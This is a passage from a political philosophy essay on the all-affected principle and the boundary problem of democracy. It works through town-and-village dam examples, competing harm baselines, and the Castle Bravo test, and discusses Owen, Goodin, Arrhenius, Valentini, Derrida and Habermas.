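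The natural solution is to require the town to justify each proposal to the people that proposal would affect. The villagers then have a claim to a hearing on the new dam whether or not the town builds it. This is Goodin's move from actual to possible effects, but it is much less demanding when it gives people a hearing instead of a vote. The town could instead give its reasons afterwards, but they would be of little use to a villager whose field was already flooded.

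### Who judges the reasons

Someone still has to decide whether a justification is good enough. If the town judges its own reasons, the duty gives the villagers very little. If each villager judges, each has a veto, which is more power than a vote. An independent tribunal avoids both results, but somebody has to appoint it. If the tribunal can stop the dam, it shares control of the dam, so the town and village would have as much reason to fight over who sits on it as over who gets to vote.

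Owen limits what the judges may do. He distinguishes discursive membership of a demos, which lets people speak and requires others to listen, from authorial membership, which gives them a part in making the decision. Affected people have discursive membership. Because they can't assume that anyone will listen, Owen argues that they also need a right to contest decisions when they can reasonably think the process ignored them. They may contest how the decision was made, but not the outcome itself. A tribunal could send the dam decision back if the council never read the flood study, but not just because the council still preferred the dam after reading it.

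This prevents the judges from taking over the town's decisions. It also lets the town listen patiently, explain its reasons and then build the dam by five votes to none.

The villagers may reasonably want more than that. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* points out that a decision made democratically in one polity "can be experienced as oppression, domination, or tyranny in another". Better explanations might not change that experience. If the town flooded the village's fields every few years and gave careful reasons each time, the villagers would still be at the town's mercy.

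Miklosi (2012), in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests*, explains what is wrong in some of these cases differently. He argues that inequality, rather than exclusion, fully explains why it seems wrong to affect people who have no opportunity to participate. On this account, the trouble with the dam might be that the town can flood the village while the village can do nothing comparable to the town. A vote could reduce this inequality, but so could giving the village control of a road or water source that the town needs. Giving the village reasons for the dam, however good, would not reduce it.

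Some forms of influence fall between a hearing and a vote. For children, who can't vote, Owen suggests that every voter could cast a second ballot for a separate list of legislators, who would hold a limited number of seats and speak for children's interests. If a bill directly affected children, these legislators could send it back and require a larger majority to pass it. A town could give the villagers advocates who have the same power. The advocates could stop a proposal that had only narrow support, but not a dam that all five townspeople want.

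### Founding a polity and governing it

Owen thinks affected people are sometimes entitled to more than a justification. His 2012 article divides the boundary problem into two parts. The first concerns the "pre-political" demos, which decides whether to constitute a polity at all, and here the affected are entitled to inclusion. The second concerns the "political" demos of an existing polity, for which he uses a version of the all-subjected principle.

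Suppose the town and village are considering a joint river authority with power to tax and make rules. Everyone affected by the choice would help decide whether to create the authority. If they created it, those subject to its rules would then govern it. It makes sense to treat the founding differently, because nobody can be subject to the rules of an authority that doesn't exist yet.

But this again gives affected people a part in a decision, so the same difficulty arises. Suppose the village wants the authority because it would pay for flood defences, while the town doesn't want to share the cost. If effects are measured against the status quo, the town alone and the town and village together are both self-consistent electorates, as they were when the village stood to gain from the dam.

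Comparing the options with each other would give both places a vote, but only once the options are clear. Identifying them is especially hard at a founding. The town could join the village, a neighbouring valley or both, and each plan gives different people a stake. Limiting the agenda to what existing bodies have legal power to do doesn't help much when the question is which bodies should exist.

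In *Populus, demos and self-rule*, Owen instead gives the founding role to stakeholders. He adopts Bauböck's principle that people have a claim to citizenship if their autonomy and well-being are linked to the self-government and flourishing of a polity. Bauböck has a powerful argument against using subjection for this purpose. The United States could legitimately occupy Germany after the Second World War, but it couldn't legitimately have annexed it. France couldn't legitimately have answered the Algerian independence movement by offering everyone equal citizenship. If people under a government's rule could claim only a vote, annexation with full voting rights would have been unobjectionable.

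Owen accepts this argument about who forms a self-governing people, but he still thinks there are compelling reasons to let those subject to ordinary laws vote on them. For constitutional decisions he would include every citizen, wherever they live. One of his examples is Ireland's 2004 referendum on ending the unconditional right to citizenship by birth in the country, in which he thinks Irish citizens abroad should have had a say. The change would not directly affect any existing citizen's rights, but it would alter who could become a citizen and therefore what kind of association the Irish belonged to.

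His rule also implies that all citizens should decide whether citizens abroad may vote in ordinary elections, because that decision concerns the status of citizens. This stops one regress inside an existing state. The rule is less helpful for the river authority, because whether a villager's life is linked to the authority's flourishing depends partly on whether anyone creates the authority.

### Whether the law settles who is subject to it

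Sofia Näsström, a political theorist, distinguished the all-subjected principle from the all-affected principle in 2011. The people bound by a law depend on which law passes, so the all-subjected principle is also decision-dependent, though it can seem safer because a law usually specifies whom it binds.

Goodin and Arrhenius address this problem in a working paper in Bowman's volume. Nobody is subject to a law until a legislature enacts it, so a rule that gave the vote only to people already subject to the law would leave nobody eligible to vote on whether to enact it. They therefore give the vote to everyone who *would* be subject to the law if it were enacted. An official can apply this wording to a single bill without predicting whether the bill will pass.

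The problem returns when there is more than one bill. Goodin and Arrhenius imagine several versions of a Swedish law against running online betting sites, including one that would bind only people living in Sweden and one that would bind everyone in the world. Suppose these two bills compete, and Swedish residents alone would choose the worldwide ban, while everyone together would choose the local one. If only the residents voted, everyone should have voted. If everyone voted, only the residents should have. Neither electorate would be self-consistent, just as none was when the dam would harm eight villagers.

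Giving a vote to everyone whom either bill would bind removes the contradiction, but it also lets the whole world vote on a Swedish betting law. Some real laws also have worldwide reach. According to the working paper, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 prohibits anyone anywhere from giving material support to terrorists.

The wording of a law can matter as much as its reach. In 1917 the United States required men aged 21 to 30 to register for military service. One can read this in two ways:

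- If you are a man of that age in the United States, you must register.
- Whoever you are, you must register if you are a man of that age in the United States.

Both versions require the same men to register. But the first, which Goodin and Arrhenius call narrow in scope, binds only those men, so only they should vote on conscription. The second, which is wide in scope, binds everyone on Earth, although most people comply without doing anything.

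Goodin and Arrhenius think the closest match to existing practice comes from reading the condition about territory narrowly and the conditions about age and sex widely, so that everyone in the United States, and nobody else, may vote. But the main attraction of this mixed reading is that it reproduces existing electorates, so supporters can't then cite that match as evidence for their principle.

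A purely narrow reading also gives the vote to the wrong people. Only polluters would vote on a law against water pollution, and those who drink the water would have no say. Many public decisions don't directly bind anyone. Goodin and Arrhenius mention going to war and closing borders, and the same is true of building a dam. A principle based on subjection to laws gives no electorate for such decisions.

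Miller's version of the principle avoids some of this because it depends on whether people are subject to a significant proportion of a state's laws, so one unusual bill would hardly change the electorate. But as Goodin and Arrhenius point out, a legislature can put the same obligations into one act or into many, so the number of laws means little. If we instead weigh laws by their importance to a person, we are asking how much they affect her.

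Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) suggest in *Enfranchising all subjected* that the all-subjected principle might best be treated as a subset of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it in any case. Being bound by a law would then be one way of being affected. Owen could accept this and still hold that only this way of being affected entitles people to a vote, but he would need to explain why.

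For everyday legislation, his scheme probably doesn't need a perfect definition. Someone who lives in Stockholm is subject to Swedish law as a whole whichever traffic bill passes, so the list of voters stays much the same from one bill to the next. The circularity remains when a decision changes whom the state rules, as annexation and secession do, and people most want a principle for such cases.

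### No general rule about who decides

In *Who Should Decide?* (2024), Laura Valentini doubts that either principle can be a general answer. She separates who should make a decision from how they should make it. Her example is a university department hiring a new colleague. The whole department could vote, or a committee could decide, with or without outside experts. Each arrangement has its merits, and the best choice depends on factors such as how divided the department is. The all-affected principle supports at most the department-wide vote, although the other two arrangements are also acceptable.

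Being affected bears more directly on how the decision-makers should decide. A hiring committee should take account of its colleagues' interests even if they have no vote. But Valentini doesn't turn this into a general rule either. The committee owes the candidates fair and professional treatment, but it shouldn't choose someone because he needs the job most.

She raises similar problems for subjection. A teacher has authority over her pupils but doesn't let them help set the exam. If someone insists on entering your flat, you may have the police keep him out without first giving him a say. It is also unclear why coercion should matter so much more than other effects, since a decision that takes away most of a person's options can limit her autonomy as much as a threat can.

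Valentini tests the principles on two votes in 2016 that excluded her as an Italian living in Britain. She thought the American presidential election mattered more to her than the referendum on leaving the European Union, yet she felt more wronged by her exclusion from the referendum. One reason she gives is that Britain could easily have let long-term European residents vote, whereas letting everyone affected vote in the American election would have been unworkable. The other is that she had moved to Britain on certain terms, and the referendum could change them without her consent. She admits that the second reason is open to dispute, because member states always had the right to leave.

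The comparison is a weak objection to the all-affected principle as an ideal. Goodin could agree that including the whole world in an American election is unworkable, and say that this excuses the exclusion without making it fair. The hiring example is harder for him to answer, because a department could give all its members a vote.

Valentini sees democracy as a family of institutions justified by other values, such as equality, stability and respect for rights. On her view, the right electorate is whichever one best serves those values in the circumstances. She doesn't define the electorate as the set of people affected, so the incoherence objection doesn't apply to her. But she offers little help when the town and village disagree about which values matter most, as they likely would in a dispute over a dam.

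Bengtson and Lippert-Rasmussen (2021), in *Why the all-affected principle is groundless*, ask why being affected should give anyone a right to inclusion. They find three reasons in the literature: that inclusion protects people's interests, that it lets them govern themselves, and that it promotes welfare. They add two of their own, equal relations and fairness, and argue that all five fail. They conclude that we should withhold belief in the principle, look for a reason nobody has yet identified, or both.

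The appeal to welfare might fail. If affected people should vote because this produces better results, they should lose their votes whenever another electorate would produce better results, even one with nothing at stake. But an argument by elimination works only if it rules out every alternative, and several reasons that can't support a right to inclusion separately might support one together.

The argument is about who should be included in making decisions, so it does not rule out a duty to justify them. But it does threaten the first stage of Owen's 2012 scheme, where being affected entitles people to help decide whether to form a polity.

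## Affected compared with what

Whether the all-affected principle promises people a vote, a hearing or only a justification, someone has to work out whom a decision affects. A decision affects a person if it makes her better or worse off, but better or worse off than what? Philosophers call the state of affairs used for this comparison a baseline. There are four main candidates:

- The before baseline is how well off the person was just before the decision.
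- The no-decision baseline is how well off she would have been if nobody had decided anything.
- The agenda baseline is how well off she would be under the other options.
- The entitlement baseline is how well off she has a right to be.

Arrhenius points out that Miller uses the before baseline when he calls the principle circular. Arrhenius himself uses the agenda baseline. The no-decision baseline comes from philosophers who study harm. Theorists who think rights determine who gets a say rely on something like the entitlement baseline. All four baselines are hard to apply to people who would exist only under some of the options.

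### One village and four baselines

Suppose the old dam keeps the eight villagers' fields dry but will collapse next year if nobody acts. The five townspeople can repair it, which would keep the village dry, or build a new dam elsewhere that would protect only the town. The town wants the new dam and the village wants the repair. On an invented scale, the villagers are at 10 while their fields are dry and at 4 if the fields flood. Suppose also that the villagers have no right to protection from a dam the town paid for, so they are entitled only to 4. The town pays for the work either way, so it belongs in every electorate.

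| Baseline | Level for comparison | Building (village at 4) | Repair (village at 10) | Self-consistent electorates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 6 worse | No effect | None |
| No decision | 4 | No effect | 6 better | Town alone, and town with village |
| Agenda | The other option | 6 worse | 6 better | Town with village |
| Entitlement | 4 | No shortfall | No shortfall | Town alone |

The before baseline gives the same contradiction as in the earlier case of the eight villagers whom the new dam would harm. The effects are reversed on the no-decision baseline, because building leaves the village where the collapse would have left it anyway, while repair rescues it. The town alone would build and affect only itself, and the town and village together would repair and affect both. The same preferences therefore produce a tie between two self-consistent electorates instead of a contradiction.

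The entitlement row counts only shortfalls, since people who get more than their due have no complaint. Its values also depend on the villagers' rights. If they have acquired a right to dry fields by relying on the old dam for generations, they are entitled to 10. Building would then leave them short, but repair would not, so no electorate is self-consistent.

### When a baseline brings the loop back

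Let b be a person's baseline and v(o) her level under option o. If gains and losses both count, an option leaves her unaffected only when v(o) equals b. So who is affected depends on which option wins when one option leaves someone at her baseline and another does not. This is common on the before and no-decision baselines, because most agendas include an option that leaves outsiders alone.

Lagerspetz thinks it is clear that only harms can give people a right to take part. An option then affects someone only if v(o) is less than b, and the loop becomes more common. The village ends up at either 4 or 10, so its claim to a vote depends on the result if the baseline is above 4 and no higher than 10. It never has a claim if the baseline is 4 or less, and always has one if the baseline is above 10.

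The agenda baseline avoids the loop because it has no fixed b, but it also removes the distinction between harming people and failing to benefit them. Someone who agrees with Lagerspetz would have to treat one option as normal, which would bring back a fixed baseline.

Defenders of a fixed baseline can also avoid the circularity by counting the effects of every option on the agenda, not just the winning one. But they must still choose a baseline, and each one gives strange results in some cases.

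### The counterfactual account of harm

Moral philosophers have a similar dispute about what it means to harm someone. The standard view, the counterfactual comparative account, is that an event harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred (Hanna 2015, *Harm*). To find out what would have happened, one considers the possible world most like ours in which the event doesn't occur.

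This is close to the agenda baseline, but it compares the winning option with whatever would have happened otherwise, which in a vote is often the runner-up. Suppose a third plan for the river would flood the villagers' houses and leave them at 0. If the voters choose the new dam but would otherwise have chosen the third plan, the account implies that the new dam benefits the village, even though a repair was also on the ballot. Which plan comes second depends on who votes, so this comparison makes the definition of the electorate circular again. Arrhenius avoids the problem by comparing all the options.

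Philosophers call this difficulty the preemption problem. In one example, a man in anger management chokes someone who has slighted him. Without the training, he would have dismembered his victim. The victim is better off than he would otherwise have been, so the account implies that the choking did not harm him. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, concludes that the comparison should be with a neutral act, in which the attacker does nothing to the victim. Thieme, in *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, instead revises the account to prioritize the "relevant alternatives". This is closer to the agenda baseline, but a democrat would still have to say whether an alternative that is not on the ballot can be relevant.

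Another standard objection concerns omissions. Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. The philosopher Ben Bradley objects that the counterfactual account implies Batman has harmed Robin, when he has merely failed to benefit him. Hanna accepts that Batman's change of mind harms Robin slightly, provided Batman would otherwise have handed over the clubs. The agenda baseline goes further, because Robin has a stake whenever giving him the clubs is an option, even if Batman never meant to. It would be odd to conclude that Robin should have a vote.

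Beckers and colleagues quote Bradley's verdict that attempts to explain the nature of harm are "a mess". The all-affected principle doesn't need a complete theory of harm, since it can count benefits too. But there is no settled account of what it means to make someone worse off that its supporters could use.

### When things were getting worse anyway

Immerman uses a simple example to argue against the before baseline. A patient has a disease that makes him steadily worse, and his doctor gives him a treatment that slows the decline. He is worse off after the treatment than before it, so the before baseline implies that the doctor harmed him. Medical researchers avoid this mistake by comparing treated patients with untreated ones.

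The mistake has absurd results when applied to the electorate. Suppose a drought is ruining a village in another country. Whatever the school board in Waco decides about its curriculum, the villagers will be worse off afterwards than before, so if we measure effects by comparing people's lives before and after a decision, they should have a vote in Waco. Anyone whose life was changing for unrelated reasons would have a claim to take part in every decision in the world.

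The obvious repair is to count only changes that the decision causes. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends such an account, on which an event harms a person if and only if it causes her to be worse off than before. The villagers then no longer get a vote in Waco, because the curriculum doesn't cause the drought, and the treatment is no longer a harm, because the doctor doesn't cause the disease.

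Immerman objects with another case. Someone pushes you out of the way of a distracted driver who is about to hit you, and you fall and skin your knee. The push makes you worse off than you were a moment earlier, but Immerman thinks it benefits you all things considered. Zhou's account concerns harm in some respect, which includes a skinned knee. Harm in some respect may be the better standard for deciding who gets a say. If the town pulls down a farmer's barn to keep a fire away from her house, she may be better off overall and still reasonably want a say in the decision.

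A causal test does less well when the town lets something happen. If the town leaves the old dam to collapse, it is unclear whether it has caused the flood, and Zhou deliberately takes no position on what causation is. The no-decision baseline does no better, since the town's neglect leaves the villagers where they would have been if the town had decided nothing. Immerman accepts this result for harm. He thinks neglecting a pet is very wrong but doesn't harm it, because the owner has failed to help. The result is harder to accept in a theory of democracy, because governments often hurt people by neglecting them. The agenda baseline does count the villagers as affected, since they would be better off if the town chose to repair the dam.

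The before baseline also depends heavily on the date of the vote. When Stockholm voted in September 2006, the trial was over and nobody was paying the toll, so bringing it back affected the commuters and leaving it off did not. If the city had voted in July, while drivers still paid, scrapping the toll would have affected the commuters by making them better off, and keeping it would not have affected them. Each option's list of affected people would have become the other's, although the choice was the same.

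More seriously, if an unjust law already bars some people from owning land, a vote to renew it leaves them no worse off than before. The no-decision baseline can give the same result if the law would have continued by default. It would be perverse to deny these people a claim for that reason.

### When every option is equally bad

The agenda baseline has the opposite weakness, because it gives no vote to people whom every option would harm equally. In Miller's case, group X could replace the harmless policy with another that also leaves group Y at −10. Y's stake would then fall from 10 to zero, so X would have taken away Y's vote by making Y's options worse.

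Y gets a vote under the before baseline if it started at 0, under the no-decision baseline if it would have stayed at 0, and under the entitlement baseline if it has a right to 0. In each case the answer is not circular, because Y ends up worse off than its baseline whichever policy wins.

Arrhenius could reply that Y has no use for this vote. Neither policy is better for Y than the other, so its members might vote at random or sell their votes. They need a chance to put the harmless policy back on the ballot, and Y has a stake in whether the ballot includes it. But this treats the choice of ballot as a separate decision with its own agenda, which someone could also narrow.

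One could instead require every agenda to include the option of doing nothing. X could then no longer confine the choice to policies that are equally bad for Y, as long as doing nothing would leave Y at 0. This rule doesn't reintroduce the loop, because Y's stake is the same whichever option wins. It fails when doing nothing would be as bad for Y as the other options.

### When someone else would do the same harm

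Suppose two towns on a river, each with five residents, want to release waste into it. Eight people in a village downstream are at 0 if the river stays clean and at −10 if one or both towns pollute it.

If one town is certain to release its waste, the other can say that its own decision doesn't affect the village. The villagers will be at −10 whether the second town pollutes, holds back or decides nothing, so on either the no-decision or the agenda baseline they have no claim to a vote there. The first town can say the same, so neither decision affects the villagers when considered separately, though together the two decisions leave them 10 units worse off.

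Now suppose the villagers can vote in both towns. They defeat each release by eight votes to five, and the river stays clean. With either town's waste out of the river, the other town's decision makes a difference of 10 units to the villagers, so they belong in both electorates. Letting the villagers vote in both towns is therefore self-consistent, and so is letting them vote in neither. Decision-dependence returns even on the agenda baseline, because what the villagers have at stake in one town depends on who votes in the other.

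The natural solution is to treat the two releases as a single decision. The villagers would be at 0 if both towns held back, so they have a stake in the combined choice and should vote on it. That seems right for two towns on the same river, but the principle doesn't determine which decisions belong together. If every polluter in the world were part of the same decision, the electorate would be nearly universal again.

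An entitlement baseline handles this case better. If the villagers have a right to a clean river, each release contributes to leaving them with less than they are due, and neither town can excuse itself by citing the other's release. This reasoning works only if the villagers do have that right.

### What people have a right to

Nozick's example of four men who propose to the same woman, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), shows why some real effects seem to give no claim to a vote. Each suitor would presumably be better off if she chose him, so each has a stake on the agenda baseline, possibly a large one. None has a stake on the entitlement baseline, because no suitor has a right to marry her and so none loses anything he was due if she refuses him.

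Arrhenius replies that Nozick ignores the possibility that some effects aren't relevant, wrongly equates having a say with having a vote, and forgets that people can have different degrees of influence. Choosing whom to marry is such a vital interest that the woman should have a veto. The suitors may still present their case and send flowers and poems, and she may ignore them or tell them to stop.

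This avoids the absurd vote, but it doesn't fully answer Nozick. *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* doubts that the suitors should have even a small say. The woman should consider their feelings, for example by refusing them kindly, but she needn't share the decision. On this view, she may decide alone because the decision is hers by right, not because she has the most at stake.

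Another of Nozick's examples separates these two explanations. Thidwick, a moose, wants to cross a lake to find more food, and the animals living in his antlers want him to stay. Nozick thinks Thidwick needn't abide by their vote, because the antlers are his. Arrhenius thinks the animals should have a vote, and perhaps a veto, if they are mentally competent and the move is a matter of life and death for them but only of greener grass for Thidwick. In his view, a large enough stake can outweigh a claim to decide alone.

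The *Self-Determination* chapter extends Nozick's point to organisations. Harvard rejected 35,315 applicants in 2016, more than its current students and faculty combined. If they could vote on admissions, the university would probably have to admit them and could hardly go on teaching. When the Navajo Nation chooses the language of instruction in its schools, textbook salesmen and English teachers elsewhere have something at stake, but the chapter argues that the decision belongs to the Navajo alone. Miller similarly argues that employees of firms bidding for a government contract shouldn't help award it, though they may have a great deal of money at stake. On an entitlement baseline, a losing bidder has a complaint only if the officials treated its bid unfairly.

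The chapter concludes that if rights determine who gets a say in all these cases, the all-affected principle adds little. Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, goes further and would limit what a group may do instead of extending the vote. A group may run its own affairs but may not injure outsiders, and it needs to give them a vote only if it can't avoid injuring them. Like Goodin's protections for outsiders, this proposal still needs a baseline to determine whether letting the old dam fail injures the villagers or merely ends a favour.

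Applying the entitlement baseline therefore requires a theory of justice, and people disagree about justice at least as much as they do about policies such as dams. Everyone affected could vote on what people are entitled to, but identifying those voters would again require a baseline. The *Self-Determination* chapter avoids this regress by arguing that some core rights, such as freedom of conscience and the right to choose one's occupation, bind any legitimate authority whatever it votes for. Those rights may be enough to settle the suitors' case, but an official probably couldn't use them to decide whether the villagers have a right to dry fields, which may be what the town and village disagree about.

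The entitlement baseline also risks confusing what is justified with what has no effect. Immerman describes a parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler. The parent does the right thing but still injures the dog. Likewise, if a town had to flood a few fields to save a city, the farmers might have no right to stop it, so the entitlement baseline would count them as unaffected. But they would still lose their fields, and it seems wrong to give them no say in which fields the town floods or how soon.

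### Choosing a baseline

The before, no-decision and entitlement baselines all bring decision-dependence back if only the winning option counts. Counting every option on the agenda removes it but leaves their other faults. The before and no-decision baselines seem to be the two weakest candidates. The before baseline needs a theory of causation to exclude the victims of distant droughts from a vote in Waco, and even then it leaves out people who suffer under an old law that the voters renew. The no-decision baseline lets governments ignore people they neglect.

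The agenda baseline is better for identifying who has a reason to care how a particular vote turns out, and it avoids the loop as long as the consequences of each option don't depend on who votes, in that vote or any other. It includes too many people when one person has a right to decide alone, and it leaves out anyone for whom every option is equally bad.

A theory of rights could correct both mistakes without replacing the comparison between options. It would leave the woman free to refuse her suitors, and it would let group Y object to a ballot on which every policy leaves it with less than it is due. But officials would need to know what people's rights are before drawing up some electoral rolls, and in the hardest cases the voters would disagree about those rights.

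## Judging who was affected before or after the decision

After choosing a baseline, an official still has to find out how each option affects people. She can forecast the effects before the vote, or someone can look back later and see whom the decision helped or harmed. Because forecasts can be wrong, the two methods can give different lists of affected people even when everyone agrees about the options, the baseline and the interests that matter.

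### Fallout beyond the danger zone

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed under a United Nations trusteeship. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as the designers had predicted, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not react. Fallout fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. The fallout also reached the people of Rongelap Atoll, whom the Americans evacuated about two days later.

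Nobody gave the crew or the islanders a vote on the test. Even if an official had wanted to consult everyone at risk and had used the danger zone to list them, she would have left out the crew.

The islanders' case is less clear. The planners knew where they lived, and forecasters had reported less favourable winds in the hours before the test. So it matters whether the list should include the people the planners expected to affect or those a careful planner would have expected to affect. The second standard seems better, because under the first, a government could shorten the list by not looking into the risks. But the government usually controls much of the evidence about what a careful planner could have known.

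### Forecasts and results

The main argument for using forecasts is that only a forecast can guide the people who draw up an electoral roll. Using forecasts also recognises the claims of people who are put at risk but escape harm. If the wind had carried the fallout away from Rongelap, the islanders would have lost nothing, but the United States would still have risked their lives.

One argument for using results is that the crew's injuries were just as serious even though nobody had predicted them. Forecasts also tend to come from people who want the project to go ahead, and results can reveal their mistakes.

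However, judging by results makes the right electorate depend on luck. Suppose a single accident at the chemical works would harm all 1,000 neighbours, each of whom faces a 1 percent chance of losing 10 units. An official who weights votes by expected stakes gives them 17 percent of the votes. If the accident happens, they had 10,000 units at stake against the town's 500, so they should have had 95 percent. If it doesn't, they should have had none. By this standard the official is wrong either way, even though she made the best possible estimate.

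Judging by results is also less accurate than it looks, because people can observe only the option that was chosen. Once the town has opened the works, nobody can see what would have happened if they had stayed closed, so if a neighbour falls ill, doctors may be unable to say whether the works caused the illness. Someone who judges afterwards is therefore still estimating who was affected, though with better evidence about one of the options.

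Stockholm largely avoided this problem by running its toll for seven months before the referendum. By the vote, residents and commuters had experienced traffic both with and without the charge. But a trial only helps if its effects appear quickly and people can reverse them. A trial would not have helped at Bikini, because a trial explosion would itself have done the damage it was supposed to reveal.

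It seems best to decide who votes by foreseeable effects, and who is owed something afterwards by actual effects. Some of the people left out might later approve of the decision, which raises the question of whether their approval could make it democratic.

### Approval after the event

Similarly, in law, if an agent signs a contract without authority, the person she claimed to represent can often ratify it later, and the contract then binds him as though he had authorised it from the start. But we can identify that person before he ratifies anything, whereas a decision that determines whom it affects also determines whose approval would count.

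In the notation used for the dam, A(o) is the set of people whom option o affects. If their preferences stay the same, they will approve of o afterwards only if it is the option they would have chosen themselves:

f(A(o)) = o.

This condition can hold only if A(o) is a self-consistent electorate, so requiring approval after the event brings back the original circularity. In the case with two self-consistent electorates, where the eight villagers would gain from a new dam, the town repairs the old one and approves of its decision by five votes to none. If the town and village had built the new dam together, they would have approved of that by eight votes to five. A majority of those whose approval counts would approve of either choice, so approval can't show which group should have decided.

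If the new dam would harm the eight villagers, neither option would win the approval of the people it affects.

Comparing the options with each other avoids this problem. All thirteen people then have a stake, and if the villagers would gain from the new dam, a later vote would reject the repair by eight to five. But an official could have identified these thirteen people beforehand, so they should all have voted the first time. The villagers might later approve of a decision from which the town had excluded them, but they still wouldn't have taken part in making it.

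People voting after a decision may also be deciding a different question. Suppose a new dam leaves a villager 6 units worse off, and demolishing it would restore those 6 units but raise her taxes by 9. She would have voted against building the dam, but now she votes to keep it. She does so because demolition is expensive, so her vote doesn't show that the town was right to build. By the time of a later vote, some of those who suffered most may have died or moved away, and a decision can change the values by which people later judge it.

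### A people that authorizes itself

Founding a state raises the same problem, because a people may not exist as a political body until someone has acted in its name. The French philosopher Jacques Derrida discussed this in *Declarations of Independence*, a lecture he gave at the University of Virginia around the bicentennial of American independence, which was published in French in 1984. He asked who really signed the American Declaration. Thomas Jefferson drafted it on behalf of the representatives in Congress, who could correct his text. The representatives signed for themselves but also in the name of "the good People of these Colonies", so by right the signer was the people.

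Derrida objects that this people did not exist as a free and independent body before the Declaration. It gained the power to authorize its representatives only through the document they signed on its behalf. In his words, "The signature invents the signer." He calls this "fabulous retroactivity" and says its proper tense is the future perfect. Once the people has signed, it *will have had* the right to sign.

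Derrida thinks it is impossible to decide whether the Declaration reported that the Americans were already free or made them free, and that the Declaration needs this ambiguity to work. The colonists could report their independence only if they already had it, and could create it only if they had the authority to do so. The text addresses this problem by declaring that the colonies "are, and of right ought to be" independent, and by appealing to the laws of nature and to God. Honig (1991), in an article also called *Declarations of Independence*, compares Derrida with the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who had dismissed such appeals to fixed truths. Honig thinks Derrida better understood that the role of these appeals is both necessary and impossible.

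Derrida describes how a founding works but doesn't show that the founders had the right to act. In 1861 the constitution of the Confederate States also began in the name of "the people", and its framers similarly created that people while keeping millions of others enslaved. The same territory can give rise to more than one people, each of which will have authorized itself if its founding succeeds. In *Legitimacy, Signature and Sovereignty in Derrida*, Kitus (2021) draws on Derrida's later writings to argue that legitimacy undermines any attempt by law or power to found itself. On that reading, Derrida offers little support for the hope that a later signature will settle who had the right to decide.

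Habermas places more hope in what happens after the decision. The legal theorist Frank Michelman had found a regress like Whelan's in constitution-making, where the rules of a constitutional convention need democratic approval and that approval needs rules of its own. Habermas (2001), in *Constitutional Democracy*, replies that this apparent paradox resolves over historical time, as long as people treat making the constitution as a long project that the founding begins and later generations continue. In a later passage that Zurn (2010) quotes in *The Logic of Legitimacy*, Habermas says that this escapes the regress only if people can understand the process in the long run as "a self-correcting learning process".

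The United States shows why this might matter. The states ratified its constitution in 1788 without the consent of the people they enslaved, and by a procedure that broke the rules then in force. Zurn points out that if legitimacy is all or nothing, no later reform can repair this. Even an amendment that corrected the exclusion would be illegitimate, because it would have to use the original constitution's procedures.

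Zurn avoids this conclusion by treating legitimacy as an ideal that a political system can approach by degrees. To judge how legitimate a system is, he would look at how close it now comes to the ideal, whether it has learned from its failures, and whether its institutions give people reason to expect this to continue. A bad beginning then counts against a constitution but doesn't make it permanently illegitimate. The Allies largely imposed the postwar constitutions of Germany and Japan, but by the time Zurn wrote, both countries had had about sixty years of decent democratic practice.

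Zurn is less convinced by Habermas's claim that later generations must see themselves as "in the same boat" as the founders. It isn't clear whether the constitution's text, the principles behind it or only the aim of founding a democracy has to stay the same. An American today might reasonably deny that she shares a project with founders who excluded so many people, and say that it became hers only when it included enough of them.

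This seems right, and it separates the legitimacy of a continuing government from that of its first decision. Giving former slaves the vote made the United States more democratic, but it did not give them a part in the ratification of 1788. Habermas's process also does not help much with a single act such as a bomb test, because no later generation can continue or correct it.

Learning can't settle who belongs, either. Suppose the town and village could each govern themselves or form a union. The separate governments might spend a century becoming fairer and more open, and so might the union. Both histories would be learning processes, so neither would show which boundary was right. Zurn says his learning criteria work with any theory of legitimacy, so the theory has to come from somewhere else.

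### Repairs that don't rewrite the vote

If the town finds that it wrongly left the villagers out, it can do something about the mistake without claiming that its decision was democratic all along.

Compensation repairs the loss. It can also improve forecasts, because a town that must pay for the damage it actually causes has less reason to underestimate that damage. But compensation doesn't give people the say they were denied, and they can accept it without agreeing to the decision. For example, the United States paid Japan $2 million in 1955 over the 1954 tests, without admitting legal liability, and a crew member who took a share of that money didn't agree to the tests by doing so.

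A review clause deals with mistakes in the forecast by requiring someone to examine the decision's actual effects after a fixed period or when new evidence appears. Fung and Gray suggest a modest use of the all-affected principle that fits this well. The principle could serve as a "tripwire", giving a reason to investigate when a decision damages important interests of people who have no influence over it. Investigators may find that these people are owed a vote, or that the problem is something else, such as a violation of their rights.

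The quality of a review depends on who carries it out. In 1986 a settlement between the United States and the Marshall Islands created a $150 million fund for damage from US nuclear tests and barred all further claims. One clause allowed the Marshallese government to ask Congress for more if injuries discovered later made the settlement "manifestly inadequate". It did so in 2000, and in 2005 the US administration told Congress that the facts did not meet the clause's conditions. The United States was judging a request about damage from its own tests, and the clause did not oblige Congress to pay anything. An independent panel could have judged the evidence more fairly.

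A right to reopen the decision comes closest to remedying the exclusion, because it gives the people left out a part in deciding what happens next. But we have to specify who may use this right. Suppose that after each vote, but before any work begins, the people affected by the winning option may hold another vote. In the case where the new dam would harm the eight villagers, the town votes to build it, and then the town and village together vote for repair. Because repair affects only the town, the town then votes alone and chooses to build, and the cycle repeats without end. The votes settle only if they reach a self-consistent electorate.

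The opposite problem arises if the eight villagers would gain from the new dam. The town chooses repair, which leaves the villagers no better or worse off, so they can't reopen the decision and the first electorate keeps control.

Both problems disappear if the right belongs to everyone who would fare differently under an option still available. All thirteen people could then vote, whichever option had won. This right would still need a limit, since a losing minority could otherwise demand a new vote every week. A sensible rule would allow people to reopen a decision only if the first vote left them out or if new evidence shows effects nobody foresaw.

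Even a well-designed right to reopen a decision can only change what has not yet happened. In April 1954 a group of Marshallese petitioned the United Nations to stop the nuclear tests in their islands. Such a right could not have undone Castle Bravo, but it could have given them a say over the tests that the United States continued there until 1958.

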